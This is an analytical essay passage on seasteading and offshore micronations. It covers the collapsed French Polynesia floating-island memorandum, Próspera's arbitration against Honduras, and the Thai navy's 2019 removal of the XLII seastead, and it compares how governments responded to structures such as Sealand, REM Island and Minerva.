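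## Why did French Polynesia drop its agreement with the Seasteading Institute?

Unlike Roy Bates, who occupied his fort without asking anyone, the Seasteading Institute sought a government's permission before it built anything. On 13 January 2017 it signed a memorandum with French Polynesia for a small group of floating islands in the territory's waters. Thirteen months later the government declared the memorandum void. The project had become unpopular shortly before an election, and the memorandum gave the Institute no right to build.

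### From the high seas to a lagoon

The Institute's founders had hoped to settle the high seas, but the Institute could not afford to build there. Randolph Hencken, its executive director, told The Real Estate Conversation, a property news site, that building in the open ocean was technologically possible but "economically outrageous to afford". Behind a reef the waves are smaller, so the platforms can be cheaper. The Institute had spent five years looking for a suitable place. It had also been short of money at times. *Seasteading in Paradise*, a feature in Reason magazine, describes a period when it had two staff members and no office.

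The Seasteading Institute's likely customers were less adventurous than its founders. Respondents to its 2013 and 2014 survey, cited by Ranganathan, preferred a stable community, controlled access and a familiar legal system. A host state could offer all of these, along with hospitals, flights and an internet connection.

A host state could also offer legal protection. A platform built in its territorial sea with its consent would not depend on a distant flag state or on the nearest navy leaving it alone. But the host could refuse consent or later withdraw it.

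Marc Collins, a businessman and former tourism minister of French Polynesia, brought the Seasteading Institute and the government together. In September 2016 President Édouard Fritch invited a delegation to look at sites near Tahiti, Tupai and Raiatea, according to the Institute's *Government of French Polynesia Signs Agreement with Seasteaders for Floating Island Project* (2017). The seasteaders were asking for autonomy from a government whose own autonomy was limited. French Polynesia governs many of its own affairs but belongs to France, and the French government would have had to approve parts of any deal.

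They also changed their sales pitch. Reuters reported that the plan, first aimed at libertarians, had found a new audience on islands threatened by rising seas. Hencken told the BBC that the project would not be "terribly radical at first", according to The National's *Real estate of the future?*.

### What the memorandum promised

Jean-Christophe Bouissou, the housing minister, signed the memorandum in San Francisco on Fritch's behalf. Reason's *Seasteading Institute Comes to Agreement with French Polynesia About Developing a Seastead* quotes a draft at length and calls it "more an agreement to come to an agreement". Ranganathan cites the signed text by paragraph, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprints an extract in *Seasteading Deal with French Polynesia*. Together, these sources give a fairly full picture of the memorandum's terms.

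| Part of the memorandum | What it provided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the project | Rising seas threaten the islands, and the project would bring new technology, research and business | How many jobs local people would get |
| Joint aim | A pilot project, feasibility studies and a "special governing framework" within a special economic zone | Which laws the framework would change |
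| Conduct of the project (paragraph 2.2) | It would respect French Polynesia's environmental standards, use renewable energy, seek no minerals and benefit the local economy | Fishing |
| Land base, or "Anchor Zone" | An area ashore under the same framework | The size of the area |
| The Institute's duties (3.1 and 3.2) | To carry out the studies that it thought useful, and send them to the government | What the studies had to show |
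| French Polynesia's duties (4) | To cooperate, and to support the project in its dealings with France | Whether to approve the project |

The two sides were to finish the legal framework by the end of 2017, which the government later gave as the memorandum's expiry date.

Seasteaders cared most about the framework. Hencken said it would draw on the best practices of more than 4,000 special economic zones. A white paper for the project's cryptocurrency proposed flexibility or exemptions in taxes, customs, labour rules and permits, according to Finance Magnates' *Varyon to Be Cryptocurrency of New Island Nations*. A minister could not grant these by signing a memorandum, and the project's backers were counting on a vote in the territorial assembly.

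Ranganathan thinks the agreement favored the Institute. The Institute chose its own studies and only had to share the results, while French Polynesia had to help it in several ways, including with the government in Paris. The promised benefits were vague. The Institute did not say which companies would come, or what would happen to local businesses if the floating islands first relied on shops and hospitals ashore and later replaced them with their own. It gave up any interest in minerals but not in fish. It also suggested that French Polynesia might supply the electricity, without discussing the strain on the local grid.

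The Institute's press release said that the memorandum required the Institute to assess the effects on the ocean and the seabed. But Ranganathan finds no specific mention of the environment in the memorandum's paragraph on studies, only a reference to undefined "principles relating to sustainable development". Her account is probably more reliable, because she quotes the text.

She also objects that the project promised to respect French Polynesia's environmental "standards" but did not accept its environmental law. This matters less than she suggests, because the islands would have floated in territorial waters, where local and French law would apply unless the new framework made an exception. Her other complaints are harder to answer. Preliminary agreements normally leave details for later, but people in Tahiti had to judge the project before they had them.

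### Blue Frontiers and its token

The signing was also the public debut of Blue Frontiers, a Singapore company that was to build and manage the islands. It shared many staff, donors and investors with the Institute. According to the Seasteading Institute's *Blue Frontiers*, impartial board members handled any conflicts of interest.

The company planned about a dozen platforms, joined by walkways, with homes, offices, restaurants and hotels under planted roofs. PM Network's *Making Waves* (2018) gives a total area of 7,500 square metres, a little more than a football pitch, for up to 300 residents. That is 25 square metres each, including their share of the hotels and offices. The Institute expected the pilot to cost between $10 million and $50 million.

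Other accounts of the plan differ on its size and schedule. A radio report in early 2018 mentioned a few dozen residents, whereas RTTNews, a financial news service, wrote of more than 300 homes. PM Network expected the builders to finish by 2020, and RTTNews expected a launch in 2022. Ranganathan complains that the project changed its name, terms and blueprints several times. The engineering magazine ASEE Prism found that much of the technical work was still in progress, and doubted that the company could raise the money.

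Blue Frontiers hoped to raise the money by selling a cryptocurrency called Varyon. According to NewsBTC, a cryptocurrency news site, the company would issue no more than a billion tokens, and anyone who bought property, shares or services from it would have to pay with them. Much of the token's appeal thus depended on islands that had no agreed site and no law to govern them. The sale also exposed the construction budget to swings in the cryptocurrency market.

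The token's promoters also revived the older sales pitch. In Tahiti the company talked about jobs and rising seas, but the promoters announced that governments would "no longer have a monopoly" on the places where people live and do business.

### The lagoon and the election

In December 2017 Collins still expected the territorial assembly to approve the framework right after the new year, already later than planned in the memorandum. Conan reports in *Pacific News Minute* that four sites were then under consideration. Opposition grew quickly after word spread that Blue Frontiers had settled on the Atimaono lagoon, on Tahiti. The reef there made building affordable, but the site was close to people who had their own uses for the lagoon, and protesters saw the islands as a threat to their waters and fisheries.

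The scheme was unpopular, and the government was in a weak position to defend it. Territorial elections were coming in April 2018, and the ruling party, Tapura Huiraatira, was already in trouble over pensions, according to Reason's *Seasteading Progress May Be Halted in French Polynesia*. In February, Fritch told a public meeting that there would be no floating islands in the lagoon. The following week, the government declared the memorandum void, saying that it had never been a legal document and had expired at the end of 2017 anyway.

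Hencken did not dispute this reading. He told Reason that the memorandum was non-binding, and that the ruling party had pointed this out to show voters there was no "backroom deal". He said the Institute had completed its environmental, economic and legal studies in 2017, so there was no need to renew the agreement.

Hundreds of people still marched in Tahiti against the floating islands in April, after the government's statement, according to a Radio New Zealand (RNZ) report that Ranganathan cites. They had some reason to be suspicious. In June, RNZ's *Floating island backers say French Polynesia project still on* (2018) quoted Collins as saying that talks with the government continued, that several mayors were interested and that the memorandum still stood, although the government had recently told RNZ that it was no longer pursuing the idea. Blue Frontiers soon advertised a $100,000 competition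 to find other host countries.

### Who was to blame?

The Seasteading Institute blames a small minority of French Polynesians, who it says spread misinformation about the project to discredit Fritch. Fritch easily won re-election, but the institute says the political fighting led to the project being postponed indefinitely. It adds that a crash in cryptocurrency prices did not help, and that the remaining money went back to the project's funders.

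Opponents called the project "tech colonialism". Before the signing, the Tahitian television host Alexandre Taliercio said the seasteaders, whom he called millionaires, seemed "to have much more to gain than we do". Others focused on tax, since the plan called for a special tax-free zone. Ranganathan quotes the journalist Hettie O'Brien, who thought the Institute sounded like "an aquatic tax lobby" whose real aim was to push existing governments to cut taxes.

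The Institute's account explains the timing better than the outcome. If the election had been the only obstacle, Fritch could have revived the project after he won, but his government was still saying in June that it had dropped the idea. The Institute also gives no examples of the misinformation, so it is hard to tell how much of the opposition was based on it. Some of the protesters' worries, such as the effect on fishing, were about matters the memorandum did not cover.

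Fritch had little to gain from the project before the election and could drop it with almost no consequences, because nobody had built anything and the Institute had no contract to enforce. The fall in cryptocurrency prices does not explain the government's withdrawal, though it may explain why the company could not build somewhere else.

### Próspera, where a statute and a treaty backed the deal

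Próspera, a private zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, had much stronger legal protection. It also lost its host's support after an election, but it is still operating.

Honduras first tried to create autonomous regions in 2011, on a model promoted by the American economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court struck them down in October 2012. That December, Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed the scheme, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution to allow similar zones, known by the Spanish initials ZEDE. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones, calls the dismissals a technical coup.

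A statute later that year let the zones make many of their own rules. It also provided that if Congress repealed it, investors would keep their rights for at least ten years. Honduras Próspera, the company behind the zone, argues in its main pleading against Honduras, the *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), that the period is actually 50 years, because Honduras gave Kuwaiti investors 50 years in a treaty and owed others equal treatment. The company also signed its own stability agreement with the government in 2021, and says it raised more than $166 million.

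Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after campaigning against the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the statute. It did not finish removing the zones from the constitution, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole framework had been unconstitutional from the start. The company says that Castro's government had packed the court.

The company had already begun arbitration in December 2022 under a free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains that the company did not first challenge the repeal in Honduran courts. The case is before a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes.

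In its October 2025 pleading, the company asks for its rights to be restored, with compensation for losses in the meantime, or else for $1.63 billion in damages. Reports usually put the claim much higher, at around $11 billion. Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) gave it as $10.7 billion, and IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still used a similar figure in April 2026. The larger figure of $10.6 billion is the company's experts' estimate of what its business plan would have been worth if Honduras had let it proceed.

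The tribunal has so far ruled only on procedure. In February 2025 it held that the company did not have to go to Honduran courts first. In March 2026 it refused to hear Honduras's remaining objections separately from the rest of the case (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 6*, 2026). One of those objections is that Próspera was not lawfully established. Honduras's withdrawal from ICSID in 2024 did not stop the case. Under a new president, Nasry Asfura, Honduras signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026, and it took effect for Honduras in August.

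His government has not restored the zones. They remain legally void, according to Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*. Próspera still operates, and in July it announced a partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA. In September it appointed its own civil prosecutor. Dagoberto Aspra, the state's chief lawyer, objected that the appointment did not fit Honduran law, as Lopez (2026) reported in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*. Days later Aspra's office filed a criminal complaint against Próspera executives for treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. Próspera then proposed talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

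The treaty gives Próspera a tribunal that Honduras cannot pack or abolish, and a chance of substantial compensation. That makes it more expensive for the state to break its promises and gives the company something to bargain with. But the treaty cannot protect Próspera's executives from arrest while the case is pending, or make Honduran officials recognize the zone's prosecutor. Even if the tribunal orders Honduras to restore the company's property, the trade agreement allows the state to pay damages instead.

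Such a claim would have helped little in Tahiti, because the Institute had no licence for a government to revoke and had built nothing. Even a sympathetic tribunal could have awarded it little more than the cost of its studies.

Próspera's claim also depends on accepting Honduran authority. The company is suing as an American investor over promises that Honduras had the power to make, and it describes the zones in its pleading as political subdivisions of Honduras. A venture that denied its host country's sovereignty would have trouble making the same argument.

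## Why did the Thai navy remove a seastead in 2019?

Chad Elwartowski, an American software engineer, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved to French Polynesia hoping to live on the Seasteading Institute's floating islands. When that project collapsed, they went to Thailand, where Elwartowski helped found Ocean Builders, a private company that put a small floating house in the Andaman Sea. This time nobody asked a government for permission. The house was afloat by 2 February 2019, and the Thai navy removed it in April. Thailand had a good legal case for controlling the structure, but a poor one for accusing its occupants of a crime punishable by death.

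### A cabin on a spar

Rüdiger Koch, a German-born engineer, designed the structure. He wanted to build a "launch loop", a still hypothetical machine for sending objects into space that would stretch for thousands of kilometres across the ocean, and he needed a watchtower at the site. According to Hakai Magazine's *The Quest for a Floating Utopia*, Elwartowski realised that the watchtower would be a seastead and that he could live in it. The two men started Ocean Builders with a plan to sell 20 more.

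The house was a two-storey octagon six metres wide. It sat on a steel spar 20 metres long and two metres across, weighted with concrete and sand to keep it upright. The builders named it XLII, after 42 in The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy. Elwartowski told Reason that it had cost about $150,000, some $30,000 more than expected (*First Seastead in International Waters Now Occupied, Thanks to Bitcoin Wealth*).

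Life aboard was less comfortable than the publicity suggested. The house leaned ten degrees, and on stormy nights the couple slept in the kitchen, close to the spar. A shopping trip took four days. They had nowhere to tie up a boat, so Koch had to fetch them, and they spent about every other week ashore.

### What they said about independence

Elwartowski told Reason that he and Thepdet followed all Thai laws and that, as far as Thailand was concerned, they might as well have been living on a boat. In a video series that the Seasteading Institute released that spring, however, he said that governments had a monopoly on land but not on the sea, which he called a "blank slate" for better governance. The videos also advertised the 20 further homes. Thepdet wrote that the house would inspire a movement of people living "outside of the jurisdiction of any government", according to GeoGarage's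 *Bitcoin couple could face death penalty* (2019).

Neither of them declared a country. Elwartowski later insisted he had never wanted to build a nation, and Ocean Builders denied planning an independent state or micronation. But anyone who says a place lies outside every government's jurisdiction is claiming independence for it, even without formally declaring a country.

In *Performing freedom*, an academic study of the venture, Simpson (2021) reports that the group did not tell the Thai authorities because it wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened in French Polynesia. The group kept the exact position secret and hoped to recruit enough investors for a whole community first, but it was also running a publicity campaign on YouTube, which made secrecy difficult.

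### Ten days in April

On 12 April a navy aircraft looked for the house, and the next day officers from a patrol ship found nobody there. The couple were ashore in Phuket for the Thai new year. They fled after reading online that they were a threat to national security.

The navy filed a police complaint under Section 119 of the Criminal Code, which covers acts that bring any part of the country under a foreign state's sovereignty or damage the state's independence. The penalty is death or life imprisonment. Sakoot (2019), in *Manhunt launched for American over 'seastead' fiasco*, dated the complaint to 12 April and said it named both Elwartowski and his partner. The navy's own chronology, in The Phuket News' *Navy in motion to remove Phuket seastead* (2019), gives 15 April and names only Elwartowski. If the 12 April date is right, the navy filed the complaint before its officers first boarded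 the house.

By 17 April immigration police had revoked Elwartowski's permission to stay in Thailand and blacklisted him. Officials also inspected the boatyard that had built the house, found it had no factory licence and ordered it to stop work. On 20 April reporters visited the site with the navy, which had already tried once to remove the house. The navy was still working out how to do so without destroying it, because the police wanted it as evidence.

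The Thai navy began removing the seastead on 22 April with about 300 personnel and three vessels, according to The Maritime Executive's *Thai Navy Tows Away "Seasteading" Platform* (2019). Employees of the company that had installed the seastead helped the navy take it apart. A landing craft carried the cabin to Phuket's deep-sea port, and a tug was to follow with the spar.

Reports differ on how far the house was from land. Reason and Simpson give 12 nautical miles, Ocean Builders said 13, several Thai newspapers said 14, and Sakoot gave 42 kilometres, or nearly 23 nautical miles. The navy gave 14.8 nautical miles from the Racha islands, south of Phuket, while Sakoot's figure is apparently the distance from Phuket itself. But the two sides published coordinates only about 260 metres apart, and both accepted that the house was outside the territorial sea and inside the contiguous zone.

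### Thailand's rights over the structure

Thailand's best argument was that the house stood in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ). In the Bangkok Post's *Tempest in a seastead*, Vice Admiral Sitthiporn Maskasem, the regional naval commander, cited Article 56 of UNCLOS, which gives the coastal state jurisdiction over structures in its EEZ, and a similar Thai announcement of 1981. The builders replied in the same article that the house was outside territorial waters, that its occupants respected UNCLOS and that removing it would be illegal. This did not answer Thailand's argument, because a coastal state's jurisdiction over structures in its EEZ applies beyond its territorial waters.

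The builders had a better argument in the wording of Article 60, which arguably exempts a private home that has no economic purpose and does not interfere with the coastal state's rights. Their own publicity undermined this argument. The house was the prototype for 20 more that they meant to sell, and Elwartowski wrote that the group had hoped to add floating hotels and an underwater restaurant. He also suggested that so many fish gathered around the house because it was the one spot that Thai fishing boats could not reach. Thailand could have quoted him as evidence that the house interfered with its fisheries, though the loss of six metres of sea would have been minor.

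Calling the house a boat would not have helped the builders either. They had not registered it in any country, so a Thai warship could have boarded it as a stateless vessel.

Thailand's procedure was weaker than its legal position. The navy said that under a navigation act of 1913 the owner should have removed the house within 30 days. The Phuket News pointed out that the navy did not say when the 30 days had ended, or whether anyone had told the owner. Only ten days passed between the first flight and the removal. Bangkok Post's *Seastead to be dismantled* reports that the attorney-general's office had advised that the country's maritime enforcement centre could act under another law, the Protection of Maritime Interests Act, which covers activities that undermine those interests. That law may well have been a sufficient basis for the removal, but an order to apply for a permit or leave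 would have been a more normal first step.

### Danger to shipping

On the day of the removal, Sitthiporn told the Bangkok Post that the house had no warning light, that nobody was controlling it and that it might overturn. He said that oil tankers used the route and that a collision could cause a spill.

*Thai Government Takes Over Seastead Near the Thai Coast* (Doherty, 2019) quotes the builders' reply. They said that the house took up less room than a fishing boat, that it had a bright anchor light and a transmitter that showed its position to nearby ships, and that passing fishermen used to wave. Both sides may have been right about the light, which could have gone out after the occupants left. By 22 April, nobody had lived there for at least ten days.

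The builders' case was weaker on notice, because Article 60 requires due notice of an installation's construction and permanent means of warning ships about it, and they had tried to keep the location secret. Officials also feared, with some reason, that the house might break loose. Simpson describes how the crew towed the spar to the site, returned the next day with the cabin and could not find the spar until later.

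Article 60 also bars installations that may interfere with recognised sea lanes essential to international navigation, but the supply route to Phuket was probably not one. Thailand could reasonably have insisted on lights, a published position and an inspection of the moorings. Once the occupants had fled, it had a fair safety argument for towing the house away.

### A threat to sovereignty?

Officials based the accusation under Section 119 on the couple's public statements. Rear Admiral Withanarat Kochaseni, who supervised the removal, said that the couple had announced their independence from the law of any state and invited others to join them. In Bangkok Post's *Navy to remove 'seasteading' floating home off Phuket coast*, Sitthiporn likewise based the complaint on their public invitations. A navy statement went further and warned of "a new state within Thailand's territorial waters",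 according to Daily Sabah's *Thailand navy boards seasteading home off Phuket coast over violation of sovereignty* (2019).

The navy's own measurements placed the house outside Thailand's territorial sea, in its EEZ. Thailand has rights over resources and structures there but is not sovereign over the sea, so the house could not take territory away from it. No foreign state was involved either. The only remaining part of Section 119 concerns damage to the country's independence, which two people in a cabin seem unlikely to have caused.

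Simpson quotes a later article in which Doherty argued that Thailand had reacted to "the intention, then, not the action". She takes the intention more seriously than he does, because the group openly wanted to challenge the state's monopoly on government. Twenty households that denied being under Thai law would have been a real problem for Thailand, and it had good reason to act before they arrived. But its power over installations already allowed it to remove the house without a capital charge.

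Patri Friedman, the Seasteading Institute's founder, criticised both sides. He wrote that nobody should listen to people who thought the high seas began at 12 miles, and that a seastead needs either a flag or the coastal state's approval. With neither, he warned, seasteaders would have "ZERO rights, other than what you yourself can enforce". He also thought that living on a strange home-made structure and dreaming of sovereignty should count as a harmless eccentricity.

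### Who could have objected?

Ocean Builders threatened to take Thailand to an international court. Thai PBS World identified the court as the International Court of Justice, while the Bangkok Post named the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Thailand's deputy prime minister, Wissanu Krea-ngam, said he welcomed the idea.

He had little to fear, because only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice. The tribunal hears some private parties, mainly in disputes about deep seabed mining. A flag state, or someone acting for it, can also ask the tribunal in certain cases to order the release of a detained ship, but XLII had no flag state.

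The owners' only other possible source of help was their home governments. The American embassy offered Elwartowski a new passport and a list of lawyers, but told him that it "could not interfere with Thai law enforcement issues". Elwartowski and Koch later complained to Hakai Magazine that neither the American nor the German embassy had helped them.

A government may take up the claim of a citizen whose property another state has wrongly seized, but normally only after the citizen has tried the local courts. Elwartowski and Koch had left Thailand instead. The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, so it could not have sued Thailand under the treaty. Germany is a party and could in principle have argued Koch's case, but it would have been disputing a power that it uses itself to license wind farms in the German EEZ. Thepdet was a Thai citizen accused by her own state, so she had no foreign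 government to turn to.

### The escape and the unfinished case

The couple escaped on Koch's yacht. Malaysian officials turned them back because they had no Thai exit stamp. They chose Singapore next because, according to Hakai Magazine, it had no extradition agreement with Thailand. Elwartowski expected to be safe once they reached its territorial waters. Eleven days after they fled Phuket, a Singaporean official stamped their passports, and the next morning they flew to Panama. Koch stayed behind for a few weeks to negotiate with the Thai government, then gave up and followed them.

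Ocean Builders told the public that the couple were only volunteers who had not designed the house, paid for it or chosen its location. This was misleading, at least about Elwartowski. Hakai Magazine later reported that he had co-founded the company and had towed the house out with Koch, checking their position by GPS.

The case slowed down in Phuket. *Phuket 'Seasteading' case stumbles along as Chad and Nadia get married* (The Phuket News, 2019) reports that a committee of local officials met for the sixth time on 21 June 2019. Police had twice asked the couple to come in and hear the charges, and planned to seek further arrest warrants if they did not. Officials had earlier spoken of a fraud charge for persuading people to buy homes. A senior prosecutor now told customs, immigration and other offices to look for any charges they could bring. It is unclear how the case formally ended, and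 there is no sign that it came to trial.

### A cruise ship that nobody would insure

In October 2020 Ocean Builders announced a much larger project. It had bought the Pacific Dawn, a cruise ship built in 1991, cheaply because of the pandemic, and renamed it Satoshi after bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. It planned to anchor the ship off Panama as a home for up to 1,500 people, with cabins from $25,000. The first residents were due to move aboard in January 2021.

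The company gave up in December. Its chief executive, Grant Romundt, said that no insurer would cover the ship's liabilities as a stationary residence. *Satoshi Floating Community on Former Cruise Ship Sold for Scrap* (The Maritime Executive, 2020) reports that without that insurance the ship could not have a crew, and would then lose its flag and its class rating, which certifies that a ship is sound. The ship had just been in dry dock for its class inspection.

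Ocean Builders had hoped that Panama would not treat the Satoshi as a seagoing ship. That would have made insurance easier and spared it about 32 of the 35 maritime treaties that Panama has joined, according to Cruise to Travel's *Satoshi, the first crypto ship, is sold for scrap*. Panama's maritime authority replied that a vessel with an engine and a flag is seagoing. The Satoshi's flag therefore brought obligations that the group could not meet, although the lack of a flag had hurt the group off Phuket.

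Hakai Magazine attributes the failure to weak demand instead, since an auction in November had sold only ten cabins. The insurance problem would have been enough to stop the project without any government sending a navy, but poor sales gave the company little reason to keep looking for a solution.

The project ended and Ocean Builders sold the ship for scrap, but a creditor or some other claimant had it arrested in Panama, which means that a court holds the vessel until someone settles a claim. By March 2021 the ship had been released and a new cruise line had bought it, according to Cruise Industry News' *Former Bitcoin Cruise Ship Sold to New Startup* (2021).

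### Homes in Panamanian waters

The company then returned to its other plan, to build floating houses called SeaPods on Panama's Caribbean coast. The site was a cove barely a kilometre offshore, well inside the territorial sea. The pods were to fly Panama's flag, and Panamanian law was to govern the contracts. The company neither claimed sovereignty nor had a special deal with Panama. Panama appealed to the group because it had easy ship registration, low taxes and no extradition agreement with Thailand.

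Progress has been slow. In 2020 the company planned 20 pods at $195,000 each. By August 2022, when the first was in the water at Linton Bay Marina, prices started at $295,000 (Skirka, *World's first floating pod homes launched in Panama starting at $295,000*, 2022). A month later a prototype slumped onto the dock at its launch event, but nobody was hurt (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Launch of futuristic, floating luxury homes goes sideways*, 2022).

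In February 2025, the Seasteading Institute's *Celebrating 6th Annual XLII Day!* reported that three prototypes were afloat and that Elwartowski was chairman of Ocean Builders' board. The previous month, Koch had completed 120 days in a chamber beneath one of the prototypes, a world record for living underwater. Ocean Builders' review of 2025 says that guests rented another pod for up to several weeks at a time. In the review, the company also promises floating communities abroad in 2026, after talks on five continents, but it names no partner and mentions no homes sold.

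The Seasteading Institute now wants a "maritime flag" for seasteads, which it says would "bypass antiquated land-based governments". Under UNCLOS, ships get their nationality from states, so a private body's flag would protect a seastead no better than Sealand's flag protected the Sarah. Joe Quirk, the Institute's president, described a more practical version to Hakai Magazine, saying he was working with several countries on laws that would make a seastead easy to register.

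## What do the outcomes have in common?

Governments stopped five of the six ventures in which founders built or began a structure at sea. Only Sealand survives, and no state accepts its claim to independence. The governments used different laws and gave different reasons. Any explanation of why they stopped the other five also has to account for Sealand's survival.

### Six structures compared

| Structure | Distance from shore | Aim | State's legal ground | Means | Time to state action | Result |
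|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM Island | About 6 miles | Regulatory avoidance | New Dutch law on sea installations | Police raid by helicopter | 20 weeks from first broadcast | Station closed, platform left standing |
| Rose Island | 11.6 km | Sovereignty | Existing Italian police and port powers | Occupation, then explosives | About 8 weeks from declaration to occupation | Destroyed |
| Florida reefs | About 4.5 miles | Sovereignty (two rival groups) | American navigation permits and shelf rights | Lawsuit | About 3 years from first claim | Permanent injunction |
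| Minerva | About 315 miles | Sovereignty | Tongan annexation | Proclamation, building party, threat of force | 21 weeks from declaration | Tonga took the reefs |
| Sealand | About 7 miles | Radio at first, then sovereignty | British ownership of the fort, firearms law | Offer of money, failed prosecution | About 15 weeks from takeover to offer | Still occupied |
| Phuket seastead | 14.8 nautical miles | Life outside any state's jurisdiction, with no declared country | Thai EEZ rights, criminal code, safety | Naval removal | 11 weeks from launch | Dismantled |

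The table leaves out French Polynesia because nobody built anything there, so its government had no structure to remove or rival claim to defeat.

### How quickly states acted

The Netherlands, Italy, Tonga and Thailand all used or threatened force, about 8 to 21 weeks after each venture started. These figures depend on what counts as the start. REM Island's 20 weeks are counted from its first radio broadcast, but counting from the start of assembly at sea would give 31. The Minervans had built their first mounds about five months before they declared independence. There was no declaration for the Phuket house, so its time is counted from 2 February 2019, when it was already afloat.

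Much of the delay came before the government noticed the venture or had a law to use against it. The Dutch raid came two weeks after the Queen signed the new act, and Thailand began dismantling the house ten days after its first reconnaissance flight. The Florida case took longest because American agencies first told the builders that they had no jurisdiction.

Federal officials had learned from earlier experience by November 1966, when lawyers for a planned island nation called Taluga mailed a notice of intent to federal offices. The promoters wanted to pile rock from Mexico on the Cortes Bank, about 110 miles west of San Diego. Menefee reports that the Army Corps of Engineers replied within six days that the bank was part of the American continental shelf, and enclosed a booklet about permits.

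Britain was no slower to act than the other states but, unlike them, it then gave up. By Grimmelmann's chronology, Bates's people took sole control of the fort on 20 April 1967, and officials were offering Bates money to leave by early August.

### Why governments acted, and why Britain stopped

Distance from shore explains little about the outcomes. The Phuket house stood more than twice as far from land as Sealand does, and Tonga's king crossed about 315 miles of ocean to claim Minerva. The founders chose to put five of the six structures fairly close to a coast because they needed supplies and customers from shore.

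Open claims of sovereignty don't explain much either. REM Island's owners never claimed sovereignty, yet they lost their station within five months. Bates declared his fort a principality and kept it. British officials had been trying to remove him before the declaration, and afterwards they mostly ignored his diplomacy. When Sealand's Belgian and French partners pressed Britain to confirm Sealand's sovereignty, officials did not answer, but they assured the Belgian government that the 1968 court ruling did not amount to recognition.

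Talk of independence did matter where the authorities feared what it might lead to. Thai officials noted that the couple had invited others to join them. In the Florida case, the district judge warned that reefs outside American control could support "unpoliced gambling casinos" or even a foreign missile base. Louis Ray, one of the builders, had testified that he would put a family on the reef and make "some semblance of a defense", then asked the court whether he and four investors were a nation.

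More of the cases involved a threat to a state's revenue or control. REM Island broke a broadcasting monopoly, and Ray was dredging after the Army engineers had refused him a permit. Tonga had less at stake, but Menefee cites reports from the time that it feared for its lobster fishing and that its king worried about competition in selling stamps to collectors.

Sealand fits this explanation too, because the 1967 law against offshore broadcasting had removed the most obvious way for Bates to harm Britain. Governments could deal with later threats without acting at sea. In 1977 his German partners explored using a possible gap in the tax treaty between Britain and West Germany to make the fort a tax haven. The Inland Revenue was concerned, but the German authorities insisted that German tax applied because the fort lay outside British waters.

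"Control" is too loose a test, because any government that removes a structure can say it feared losing control. A stricter test is whether the venture was already doing something that the government banned or licensed elsewhere. REM Island's broadcasts and the Florida dredging clearly meet that test. With Minerva and the Phuket house, the governments were mostly worried about what might happen later.

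Danger to shipping, which governments often cited, was probably more of a legal argument than a motive. REM Island was as much of an obstacle after the raid as before, yet the Dutch state let it stand for decades. Sealand was arguably the most dangerous of the six to passing ships, because people on it repeatedly fired at or near them, including at a survey minesweeper in December 1967. The navy responded in 1972 by telling its survey ships to stay half a mile away.

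Fear of imitation was strongest in the Pacific. Fiji's prime minister raised it within weeks of the Minervan declaration, and a British diplomat predicted claims from "every crackpot with an ounce of imagination". Sealand did inspire a copy in March 1968, when two of Bates's men tried to found their own state on another wartime fort, Shivering Sands. They ran short of food and had to be rescued. Britain still decided that November to leave Bates alone. It had only a handful of forts to worry about, whereas the Pacific governments had dozens of reefs, which may be why the same fear led to different decisions.

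The remaining explanation is that governments act when removal is easy. REM Island's crew did not resist, Minerva was empty, and the Phuket couple had fled. In Florida, the government needed only a court order. Sealand, however, had an armed family aboard, and the Ministry of Defence's May 1968 plan involved either bringing a frigate alongside or landing a boarding party from two helicopters.

Britain had little reason to remove Sealand in 1968, and removing it would have been difficult, so its decision not to act does not by itself show which mattered more. The extension of British waters in 1987 made removal legally easier, but Britain did not act even after more shots in 1990. In June 2006, a fire forced Sealand's only occupant off the fort on a Friday, and Michael Bates did not return until the Sunday. For two days the government could have taken the fort without confronting anyone. It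 did not try, although the fort was badly damaged and officials had little time to plan. The lack of a reason to act therefore explains Sealand's survival better than the difficulty of removing it, at least in recent decades.

### What the wider survey of micronations found

Most micronations are on land, where states have no doubt about their jurisdiction. *Micronations*, Hobbs and Williams's survey of a field with about 100 active examples, found that governments' responses ranged from benign to violent. Some governments treated a micronation as a threat to their authority and acted quickly, while others ignored it as unserious.

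Liberland drew one of the harsher responses. Its founder, the Czech politician Vít Jedlička, claimed a patch of land on the Danube in 2015 that neither Croatia nor Serbia wants. Croatia refuses to claim the land because it would then have to accept a border under which it would lose more territory elsewhere. It has still blocked access, fined supporters for crossing its border illegally and banned Jedlička from the country. Hobbs and Williams attribute these measures to concern about setting a precedent.

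Britain reacted far less strongly to a claim on Rockall, an uninhabited rock 167 nautical miles west of the St Kilda islands. Greenpeace activists landed there in June 1997, rejected British sovereignty and declared the rock the capital of a global state called Waveland. Britain ignored them, and they left after 42 days. Hobbs and Williams recount in a 2021 essay that more than 200 Japanese communities declared independence in the 1980s, mostly to attract tourists, and that a government minister signed a mock treaty of friendship with one of them. Evidently, even widespread declarations of this kind do not worry a government if the communities keep paying their taxes.

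Hobbs and Williams's main conclusion is that states insist on enforcing their own laws, whether they respond gently or harshly. Australia did not reply when the wheat farmer Leonard Casley declared his land independent in 1970, but its courts repeatedly held that he owed income tax. Some founders avoid this conflict by obeying the law while still claiming independence. For example, the Republic of Molossia, in Nevada, pays its local property tax but calls it foreign aid.

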